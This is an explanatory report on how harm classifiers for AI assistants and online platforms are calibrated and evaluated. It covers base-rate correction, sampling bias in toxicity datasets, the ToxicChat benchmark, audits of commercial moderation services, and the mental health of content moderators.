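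This makes the Anthropic figures hard to assess. In a validation test, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. That is good agreement, but if the classifier wrongly rated 0.05% of all conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Report counts are even less informative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. Neither company says how many conversations or uploads it checked, so neither count gives a base rate.

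### Correcting a score for a changed base rate

A classifier that fits its training data well outputs the probability of harm given the text, for the mix of examples it was trained on. For a text x, Bayes' rule gives:

model's odds = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × training odds of harm

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often such a text occurs among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. If that ratio is the same in deployment, only the last term changes, so:

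corrected odds = model's odds × (deployment odds of harm / training odds of harm)

When a classifier trained on half-harmful data gives a conversation a score of 0.9, its predicted odds of harm are 9 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the odds there are 1 to 999, and the corrected odds for this conversation are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

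The correction divides every conversation's odds by 999, so the ranking of conversations stays the same. A company can get the same decisions by keeping the original scores and changing the threshold. To mark only conversations that are more likely than not to be harmful, it would need a threshold of 0.999 on the original scale instead of 0.5.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived this correction using the example of case-control studies, in which medical researchers recruit as many sick people as healthy ones though few people in the population are sick. They described the formula as well known and added a method for when nobody knows the new base rate. The method takes the share in the training data as its first estimate, uses it to correct the scores on new, unlabelled data, takes the average corrected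 score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on equal numbers of two classes and tested on data where one class made up only 10%. Correcting its predicted probabilities with the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. The paper's method, which had to estimate the share, put it at 14.7% and reached 93.6%. That error of nearly five percentage points reduced accuracy only slightly, but an error of the same size would make the estimate useless for harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations.

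Developers can also deal with the base rate during training. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect the class shares in its training data, unless the developers give the classes different weights, in which case the probabilities reflect those weights instead. Developers of speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, often don't know the base rate in advance, so they commonly train the system to output the likelihood ratio and let whoever uses it supply the base rate. That would also suit a moderation service whose customers run anything from a homework helper to an open forum.

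### Why the correction fails on flagged data

The correction assumes that harmful conversations look the same in training and deployment, and that harmless ones do too. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in class shares alone "prior probability shift", and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) gives "label shift" as another name for it. Saerens and colleagues say that the correction requires choosing training examples by their label only, "and not on the basis of x". A classifier or keyword rule that flags conversations violates this requirement because it chooses them by their text, which is x here.

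Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, half with explicit abuse and half with veiled abuse. Some harmless conversations, such as crime fiction or jokes between friends, also use explicit or veiled language. As in the earlier example, the flagging system catches 90% of the explicit abuse and 10% of the veiled abuse. The company trains a classifier on the confirmed flags and an equally weighted random sample of harmless conversations, then corrects its scores using the true base rate.

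| Language | Harmful | Harmless | True probability of harm | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Veiled | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 0 | 979,020 | 0% | 0% |

The corrected scores for all conversations add up to about 971 harmful ones, close to the true 1,000. But the classifier scores explicit conversations eight times higher than veiled ones, even though both are equally likely to be harmful. With a threshold of 2%, it would flag all the explicit conversations and none of the veiled ones.

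*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that errors in log odds stay the same size when the base rate changes. In the example, the odds are too high by a factor of 1.8 for explicit language and too low by a factor of five for veiled language, both before and after the correction.

The harmless examples can cause the same problem. HERALD wrongly marked none of the harmless programming and arithmetic prompts in its test, but between 3% and 6% of those in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Its false positive rate in use would therefore depend on how many of a company's customers write code. If a training set's harmless examples were all conversations whose flags had been rejected, it would contain few of the conversations that are easiest to recognize as harmless. The 7% precision estimated above for the attack detector also assumes that its error rates would be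 the same on real traffic.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a more flexible correction, which divides each class into subclasses and uses unlabelled data to estimate how their shares have changed. In the example, this could in principle restore the balance between explicit and veiled abuse, but only if the training data contained both.

### Choosing a metric

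Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless for evaluating a classifier when harm is rare. The example classifier gets 99.0% of the million conversations right, but a classifier that never marked anything as harmful would get 99.9% right.

Developers often use a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Recall depends only on harmful examples and the false positive rate only on harmless ones, so the curve doesn't change with the share of examples that are harmful. This makes it useful for comparing how well classifiers separate the two classes, but it doesn't show how many flagged conversations are actually harmless. Suppose two classifiers both have 95% recall, but the first has a false positive rate of 1% and the second 0.1%. They would be only 0.9 percentage points apart on the ROC plot. If one conversation in 1,000 is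 harmful, the first would have a precision of 9% and the second 49%.

A precision-recall curve would show this difference clearly if the test set had a realistic base rate. On a test set that is half harmful, the two classifiers have a precision of 99.9% and 99.0%. Even on ToxicChat, a public dataset of real chatbot requests in which 7.1% of prompts are toxic, the worse one would still reach 88%. The area under this curve for hateful threats, 0.851 in OpenAI's 2023 paper, would also be lower in ordinary traffic if the test set had a larger share of threats.

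A realistic test set has to be very large. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a team would need about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* therefore recommends traditional tests with deliberately chosen prompts for rare but severe risks. A team can measure a classifier's recall on a set enriched with harmful examples that the classifier itself did not flag for inclusion, and its false positive rate on a large random sample. The team can then combine these two figures with a separate estimate of the base rate to calculate precision.

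Williams and colleagues measured how much selected examples can mislead people about an assistant's behavior. OpenAI keeps a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 21% of the harassment prompts in this set, about 330 times its rate in real traffic. The order of the problems also differed between the set and production. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual content prompts, but in production, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence.

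The researchers also checked whether each kind of test could predict if a problem would become more or less common with a new model. Across 13 cases where the production rate changed by at least half, the selected prompts predicted the right direction in 7, while new replies to a uniform sample of real conversations did so in 12. Three of the selected prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change. The uniform sample predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

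### When a low threshold is a deliberate choice

Low precision can be a reasonable price for catching more harm. Suppose that missing a harmful conversation costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false, and p is the corrected probability of harm. Marking the conversation is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of marking it:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

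The company should mark a conversation as harmful whenever the odds of harm are above C_false / C_miss, where C_false is how bad a false alarm is and C_miss is how bad a miss is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should mark everything with a probability above 1%, even though about 99 of every 100 conversations just above that threshold will be harmless. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is harmful, the same threshold is about 0.91 on the uncorrected scale of a classifier trained on half-harmful data, which looks very cautious about raising an alarm.

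How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier that detects possible suicidal thoughts and also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. When the classifier flags a conversation, Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis resources. A novelist may find the banner annoying but can keep writing, whereas blocking the conversation would be much worse for her.

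Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks (attempts to get around an assistant's safeguards) uses a low threshold in another way. It has two stages, like OpenAI's arrangement with Safety Reasoner. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the first stage can have more false positives because its flags do not lead directly to refusals. The United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* says this stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. At these rates, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 first-stage flags and 500 refusals, so the system would clear about 99% of the flagged exchanges.

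The United Nations University article calls the 0.05% a false positive rate, but it is a refusal rate, which also includes attacks the system correctly stopped. The actual false positive rate could be lower but can't be much higher.

The first stage's threshold is deliberately low, so a flag means only that an exchange deserves a closer look. If a team later used the flags as labels and trained a classifier to treat all 55,000 flagged exchanges as harmful, the classifier would learn that low threshold instead of the policy's standard for harm.

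A company can tell a deliberate choice from a bias by comparing the corrected scores with what reviewers find. About 1% of the conversations that score about 1% should be harmful, whatever kind of language they use. In the example, nearly 5% of the veiled conversations that score 1% are harmful, and the explicit ones are harmful just as often but score 8%. The company's view of how serious each kind of error is can justify a lower threshold for everyone, but it does not explain that difference in scores.

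### Why an assistant's refusals need a different remedy

If an assistant declines the same prompt 90 times out of 100, the 90% measures how often it refuses, not how likely the request is to be harmful, so the odds correction does not apply. The refusal rate depends on how many harmful requests the training data contained, which replies the developers rewarded in training, and the system prompt. Anthropic says that it shapes Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm through the system prompt and through reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers.

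An assistant can also respond in ways that fall between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes safe completions, a training method that teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, sometimes by giving a partial or general answer. In the custody case, an assistant could decline to search for the ex-husband's address but explain how courts and professional process servers locate people. A single threshold is not enough to decide between that answer, a full answer and a flat refusal.

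## What toxicity datasets show about biased selection

AI companies do not publish their flagged conversations, so most of the direct evidence on biased selection comes from research datasets of abusive social media posts, many of them collected between 2016 and 2020. Like AI companies, the researchers who built these datasets had to search for abuse because it is rare in ordinary traffic, and how they searched affected what classifiers learned. One classifier marked most tweets about sport as abusive. Others marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as other tweets.

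These classifiers also transfer badly to AI assistants. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that those trained on older data miss many toxic requests to a chatbot. Audits published in 2025 still found large errors in commercial moderation systems, but the auditors could not see the training data, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from selection.

### How researchers enriched their datasets

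Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets. On average, 36.7% of the content was abusive, but they estimate that the share on real platforms is probably below 1%. Without correction, a classifier trained on the average dataset would overestimate the odds of abuse about 57-fold on a platform where 1% of posts are abusive. Two datasets from gaming forums contained only about 1% abuse because their creators had not searched for it.

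*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) distinguishes two ways to get more abuse into a dataset. In focused sampling, researchers search for keywords or topics that often occur with abuse and label only what the search returns. Waseem and Hovy built a widely used dataset this way in 2016, by searching Twitter for 17 terms. In boosted random sampling, researchers draw a random sample, then add posts from a source that is rich in abuse. One such dataset combines random Wikipedia comments with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Another, by Founta and colleagues (2018), adds tweets that have a negative tone and contain a term from a hate speech list.

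Focused search and boosted random sampling change a dataset's vocabulary in different ways. With focused search, the harmless posts come from the same few topics as the abusive ones, much as they do in a training set made only of flagged conversations. Boosted random sampling keeps many harmless posts from ordinary traffic and mainly changes the abusive portion. The Wikipedia dataset is probably the closest of these to an AI company's flagged data, because its extra comments were selected through an enforcement decision.

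Wiegand and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on six datasets. The F1 scores below are averages for abusive and harmless posts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training dataset | Sampling | Share abusive | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on Founta's tweets |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia comments | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 | 85.8 |
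| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | Focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 55.7 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 | 60.9 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 | 65.9 |

Focused sampling has the advantage of capturing more implicit abuse, which flagging systems tend to miss. For example, a search for a contentious topic can turn up a sexist remark that contains no insult. But classifiers trained on these datasets did badly on other datasets. The classifier trained on Waseem's tweets scored 60.9 on Founta's tweets, while the one trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8. Different definitions may explain part of this gap, since Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, while Founta's labels cover abuse in general.

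The counts of abusive words are rough. Three native speakers checked a version of the word list for Razo and Kübler's *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2020) and judged many entries inoffensive, including "aloof" and "gossip".

### Topic words and prolific authors

The classifier trained on Waseem's tweets did surprisingly well on that dataset, even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word. To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in each dataset. In Founta's, they were nearly all insults and swearwords. In Waseem's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football.

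Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so its precision was at most about 7%. The classifier would have made this mistake even if every training label had been correct, because the training set contained hardly any harmless tweets about sport.

When the researchers removed 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, the classifier's F1 score on its own dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. These words made up only 0.2% of the vocabulary. Removing the 17 search terms instead reduced the score to 76.3, so the classifier's predictions had relied partly on the terms Waseem and Hovy used to find tweets.

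The other focused datasets had similar problems. In Warner's dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was one of the most predictive words. In Kumar's, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

In Waseem's dataset, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by recognizing one person's style and favourite subjects. Two other research teams had reported that information about the author improved detection, but had tested this only on Waseem's dataset.

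The same could easily happen with flagged conversations. If reviewers investigate one persistent abuser and flag everything on the account, that user may supply hundreds of examples. A company can limit the number of examples per user, but if it separates text from user IDs before training, as Anthropic says it does, it would have to apply the limit before that step.

Razo and Kübler questioned how much of the difference between datasets comes from sampling, because Wiegand and colleagues had compared text from different websites. From each of two large collections, Wikipedia comments and posts from the platform Civil Comments, they drew samples of 20,000 posts, some random and some limited to posts containing topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Switching from random to topic sampling lowered the F1 score for abusive posts from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9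 on Civil Comments. The gap between the two collections was larger, at 32 points for the random samples and 23 for the topic samples. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method.

Razo and Kübler's finding usefully corrects the comparison of F1 scores, but it does not weaken the football result, because they tested each classifier on the same kind of sample it had trained on. A classifier that treats "football" as abusive does well on such a test and fails only on ordinary posts about football.

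### Identity terms

Boosted random sampling can also teach a classifier misleading associations. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on Wikipedia comments. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that the classifier tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues found that several identity terms appeared too often in the comments labelled toxic. The same kind of imbalance later caused OpenAI's "all immigrants." error.

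Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found a similar pattern in a version of the Wikipedia data. They sorted the comments into 20 topics, and in one small topic the word "gay" appeared in 67% of the offensive comments.

Enrichment is probably only part of the cause. People use "gay" as an insult on Wikipedia, so the word might be associated with toxicity even in a random sample. The classifier also needed enough harmless sentences containing the word to learn that it is not an insult in itself. Dixon and colleagues added such sentences, which reduced the bias somewhat.

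### African American English

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and compared how often each classifier labeled tweets in two dialects as abusive. They took the tweets from an existing collection in which a language model, built with census data on where people tweeted from, estimated how closely each tweet matched the language of different groups. From this collection they selected 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly "white-aligned". These groups are only a proxy for race, since not all African Americans use African American English and some people of other races do.

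| Training dataset | Sampling | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Focused | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (2016) | Focused | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson (2017) | Focused | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson (2017) | Focused | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Golbeck (2017) | Focused | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta (2018) | Boosted random | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
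| Founta (2018) | Boosted random | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Nobody labelled the tweets as abusive or not, so these are not false positive rates. Black-aligned tweets might contain more of some kinds of abuse, though Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech. They also repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word, once with a racial term and once with a sexist one. The gap narrowed in most cases but did not disappear.

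Keyword searches probably contribute to the gap. The racial term appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Black-aligned tweets made up only 7% of the two groups combined, but a search for that term would have drawn about half its results from them. Founta's dataset started from a random sample but was then boosted with a list of terms also used for Davidson's 2017 dataset, so it has the same weakness.

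The labels must also contribute to the bias, because oversampling a dialect does not by itself make a classifier treat it as abusive. If annotators had labelled casual uses of these words as harmless, the search would have given the classifier plenty of examples of harmless African American English. Razo and Kübler cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which annotators marked fewer tweets in this dialect as abusive when the instructions pointed out the author's dialect and likely race.

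### When more harmless examples make a classifier worse

Adding harmless posts to balance a dataset with too much abuse can also cause problems. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of the field by Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), cites a 2019 finding by Swamy and colleagues that classifiers might perform worse on other datasets when a large majority of their training examples are harmless.

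Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia comments and tested them on tweets. They kept all 15,362 toxic comments and varied the number of harmless ones, up to 144,324. With more harmless comments, the classifiers caught less of every kind of abuse but correctly recognized more of the harmless tweets. The overall F1 score barely reflected this trade-off, at 89.6 with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments and 89.9 with the full dataset. Increasing the size of a balanced dataset from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference.

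Much of this is the base-rate effect described earlier, and a company could catch many of the missed cases by lowering the threshold. The result does not show that a classifier learns anything false from harmless examples.

The topics of the harmless examples were a more serious problem. Eleven of the 20 topics were about Wikipedia, such as editing articles or deleting images. These topics made up 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained only on them marked many harmless tweets as toxic, apparently because it had learned to associate anything unlike discussion of Wikipedia with toxicity.

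Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then removed the harmless comments on these topics from the full training set. The share of tweets that the classifier got right rose for every type:

| Type of tweet | Full training set | Without harmless comments about Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% |
| Harmless | 96% | 97% |

A lower threshold could not have produced this improvement, because it would have caught more abuse but also raised more false alarms. The improvement must come from the change in topics. On Wikipedia, the F1 score stayed at 89.

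Removing such examples makes sense mainly when a company will use the classifier on traffic that differs from its training data, for instance if it trains on consumer chats but serves business customers. For an assistant, the equivalent of Wikipedia editing might be homework or code.

The 96% accuracy on harmless tweets also hides poor results on a small group of them. One topic in the Wikipedia data consisted mostly of swearing, and 97% of its comments were toxic. About 0.1% of the harmless tweets, or roughly 50, were in the same topic, and the classifier recognized only 26% of them as harmless. It would therefore flag most posts by people who swear without abusing anyone, but these errors would hardly affect the average.

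### ToxicChat: a random sample of chatbot requests

Lin and colleagues instead started with a random sample of requests to a public chatbot demo of Vicuna, an open-source model, from March 30 to April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed noisy messages and the few that were not in English. Four researchers first labelled a trial set of 720 requests. They agreed on 96% of them, and 7.2% were toxic.

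To save work, the team then used Perspective as a pre-filter, treating every request it scored below about 0.037 as harmless without reading it. In the trial, this would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic requests. In the first stage, the filter removed 4,668 of 7,599 requests, leaving 2,931 to label. The team later labelled another 2,756 and used GPT-4 to look for toxic requests the annotators had overlooked. The final dataset has 10,166 requests, of which 7.1% are toxic.

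ToxicChat therefore has a mild form of the selective labels problem. The filter's miss rate was about 2% (1 in 48), but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 11%. ToxicChat also tested classifiers only on requests people had labelled, so toxic requests that the filter missed can't lower the classifiers' scores.

The 7.1% rate is a poor estimate of how often people misuse commercial assistants. The demo was free and anonymous, and probably attracted people who wanted to see what they could make it say. The share of undesired text in OpenAI's random samples of its own traffic was about half as large, though OpenAI labeled that text under a different policy.

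#### Existing classifiers on chatbot requests

Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic requests at the 0.7 threshold its developers recommended. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most requests that either system flagged were toxic, with a precision of 91% for Perspective and 84% for OpenAI's service. HateBERT, a research model, caught 77% of the toxic requests, but its precision was 6.3%, lower than flagging requests at random would give.

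Perspective had missed only about 2% of toxic requests as a pre-filter, and its result here differs because the threshold was different. Toxic requests generally scored higher than harmless ones, but very few reached the 0.7 threshold. Some of the apparent failure to transfer from comments to chatbots therefore comes from a badly chosen threshold, which a company can fix without new training data.

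Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model on several older datasets and on ToxicChat, and tested each version on ToxicChat. Some of the older datasets contain text written for or by language models instead of social media posts. The last column shows the share of jailbreaks that each version marked as toxic.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
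| HSTA (hate speech) | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| MovieReview | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| RealToxicPrompts (prompts for language models) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
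| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

ConvAbuse, which contains conversations with chatbots, was the best of the older datasets, although its score varied a lot between training runs. Combining all six datasets gave a lower F1 score than ConvAbuse alone, so adding data from other settings did not help.

Differences in labelling policy explain little of the gap. ToxicChat counts jailbreaks as toxic even when politely worded, while people labelling online comments had no reason to look for them. Jailbreaks make up about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic requests. Without them, the model trained on Jigsaw's comments would have caught about 24% of the toxic requests, and the one trained on ToxicChat about 64%.

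The ToxicChat model still had an unfair advantage, because the same team had selected and labelled its training and test data. The gap between 28.4 and 72.1 therefore reflects differences in language, selection and labelling, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reply helps identify a toxic request. A model given both the request and the reply scored 72.6, almost the same as one given only the request. A model given only the reply scored 63.3.

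### Audits of commercial systems in 2025

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services between March and August 2024 and reported their error rates. The table compares two of their datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hateful texts in Civil Comments are mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate speech.

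| Service | Hate missed, Civil Comments | Hate missed, SBIC | False positive rate, Civil Comments | False positive rate, SBIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 25.1% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 42.0% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 53.4% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 21.8% |

The comparison probably exaggerates how much worse the services are at detecting implicit hate speech, because the auditors kept only the Civil Comments texts that all annotators agreed on, and those are easier to classify.

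Errors also varied greatly between groups. The auditors gave Google's service 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people from ToxiGen, and it marked 385 of the 400 as toxic, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. This looks like the identity-term bias that Dixon and colleagues found in 2018, though its cause is unknown.

As with ToxicChat, some errors came from the threshold. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate speech.

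Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including newer moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They generated about 1.3 million sentences from templates that combined 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. Because only the group changed from one sentence to the next, they could measure how much the group affected the score.

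The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems disagree somewhat less in practice than these scores suggest, because they use different scales. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63.

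The results for positive sentences are more encouraging. Five of the seven systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02, so naming a group was usually not enough to produce a high score. The other two, Perspective and Mistral's service, averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Template sentences are much simpler than real conversations, and developers have since replaced several of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes in use.

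### Sampling, labels and policy

The clearest way to trace an error to sampling is to change the examples, keep the labelling rules the same and see whether the error changes. The experiment with Wikipedia topics did this, as did Dixon and colleagues when they added harmless sentences. The football error also comes from sampling, since no reasonable policy treats the word "football" as abusive.

The bias against African American English probably comes from both sampling and labels. Better sampling alone might not remove it, because annotators who misread the dialect would mislabel it in a random sample too.

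Other errors partly reflect disagreement about what counts as abuse. The classifier that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on Wikipedia comments caught 94% of generally abusive tweets but only 26% of sexist ones. Wikipedia's annotators had judged whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a discussion, and many sexist tweets do not fit that description. The training data also contained few examples of sexism, so both the annotators' criterion and the lack of examples may have contributed to the low rate.

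In Fasching and Lelkes' audit, policies differ most clearly on positive sentences that contain a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. A company that considers a slur hateful in any context would call OpenAI's scores misses, while one that judges the whole sentence would call Claude's scores false alarms. Collecting a more representative sample would not settle this disagreement.

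### How far posts resemble conversations with an assistant

Selection should mislead a classifier in the same way for posts and conversations. If nearly all flagged conversations about chemistry are harmful and the training set has few harmless ones, a classifier can learn to treat chemistry as harmful, just as classifiers did with football. The size of the effect may be quite different, though. Wiegand et al. and Davidson et al. used simple classifiers that relied heavily on individual words and short phrases. Current language models learn much more about how people use a word before they are trained on any safety data, which should make such mistakes less common.

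Abuse in online posts also differs from misuse of an assistant. An abusive post usually attacks someone directly, so its wording often reveals the abuse. Someone misusing an assistant may politely ask for help harming a person who never sees the conversation. Lists of slurs and datasets of insults therefore do little to help detect a request to track down an ex-partner.

Conversations also depend more on context. Of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 62 have labels for individual posts, and the annotators appear to have seen the whole thread in only three. ToxicChat also lacks this context because it contains only first messages. In the custody example, it would leave out the user's explanation.

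## How stress and fatigue change moderators' labels

Many people who review abusive material for a living have symptoms of depression or trauma. These moderators may well make more labeling mistakes than others, but the studies cited here do not measure this, and none of them covers people who review conversations with AI assistants.

Researchers have directly measured some other effects on labels, and most are small. Annotators call slightly fewer tweets hateful towards the end of a batch, and professional moderators are slightly more likely to believe a headline they have seen before. A queue full of abuse may also shift a moderator's idea of what counts as abuse, though experiments on other kinds of judgement have found shifts in both directions.

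### How the work affects moderators

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators found through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they spent three hours a day on distressing material and reported 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks. On a questionnaire, nearly half scored above the usual cutoff for depression and 26% above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

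The team also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support. The two groups had similar incomes and hours. Trained interviewers also made diagnoses this time, and they found much less illness than the questionnaires suggested. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Eight scored above the depression cutoff, and the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three.

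No one in the comparison group had a current mood disorder, and the paper reports that the moderators' risk was eight times as high. If one comparison worker had had a mood disorder, the ratio would have been about four. The moderators were also more likely to have ever had major depression (58% compared with 27%), but nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so some may have been depressed already. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in mood disorders.

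Researchers at Middlesex University ran two larger surveys. They recruited participants for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024) through professional networks and social media, so people who felt harmed by the work may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at a single company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), and 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Self-selection matters less with such a high response rate, and a smaller share of moderators had symptoms of depression than in the first survey. But these moderators were also younger and mostly in Asia, which may explain some of the difference.

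| Group | People | Above a depression cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| International moderators, Gauthier and colleagues | 166 | 48.5% |
| US moderators, Gauthier and colleagues | 19 | 42.1% |
| US comparison workers, Gauthier and colleagues | 26 | 30.8% |
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 | 47.6% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | 33.8% |

The Middlesex surveys used a different questionnaire than Gauthier and colleagues did, so the last two rows can be compared with each other but not with the first three.

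Both Middlesex surveys report a dose-response effect, meaning that distress rises with exposure. In the earlier one, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. At the single company, people exposed daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale than those exposed weekly or monthly. But the weekly or monthly group scored only 0.2 points higher than people with even less exposure, so distress there was notably higher only among those exposed daily and did not rise steadily with exposure.

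Gauthier and colleagues found no significant relationship between symptoms and daily hours of distressing content. This does not contradict the other surveys. Most moderators in the Gauthier study spent about four hours a day or less on such content, perhaps because employers cap it, so the study compared longer with shorter daily exposure. It included almost nobody who rarely saw such content.

Working conditions also seem to affect moderators' distress. In the 2024 survey, the relationship between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about how the work helps users, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good workplace can protect moderators. But distress could also make moderators feel less supported and guiltier about taking breaks.

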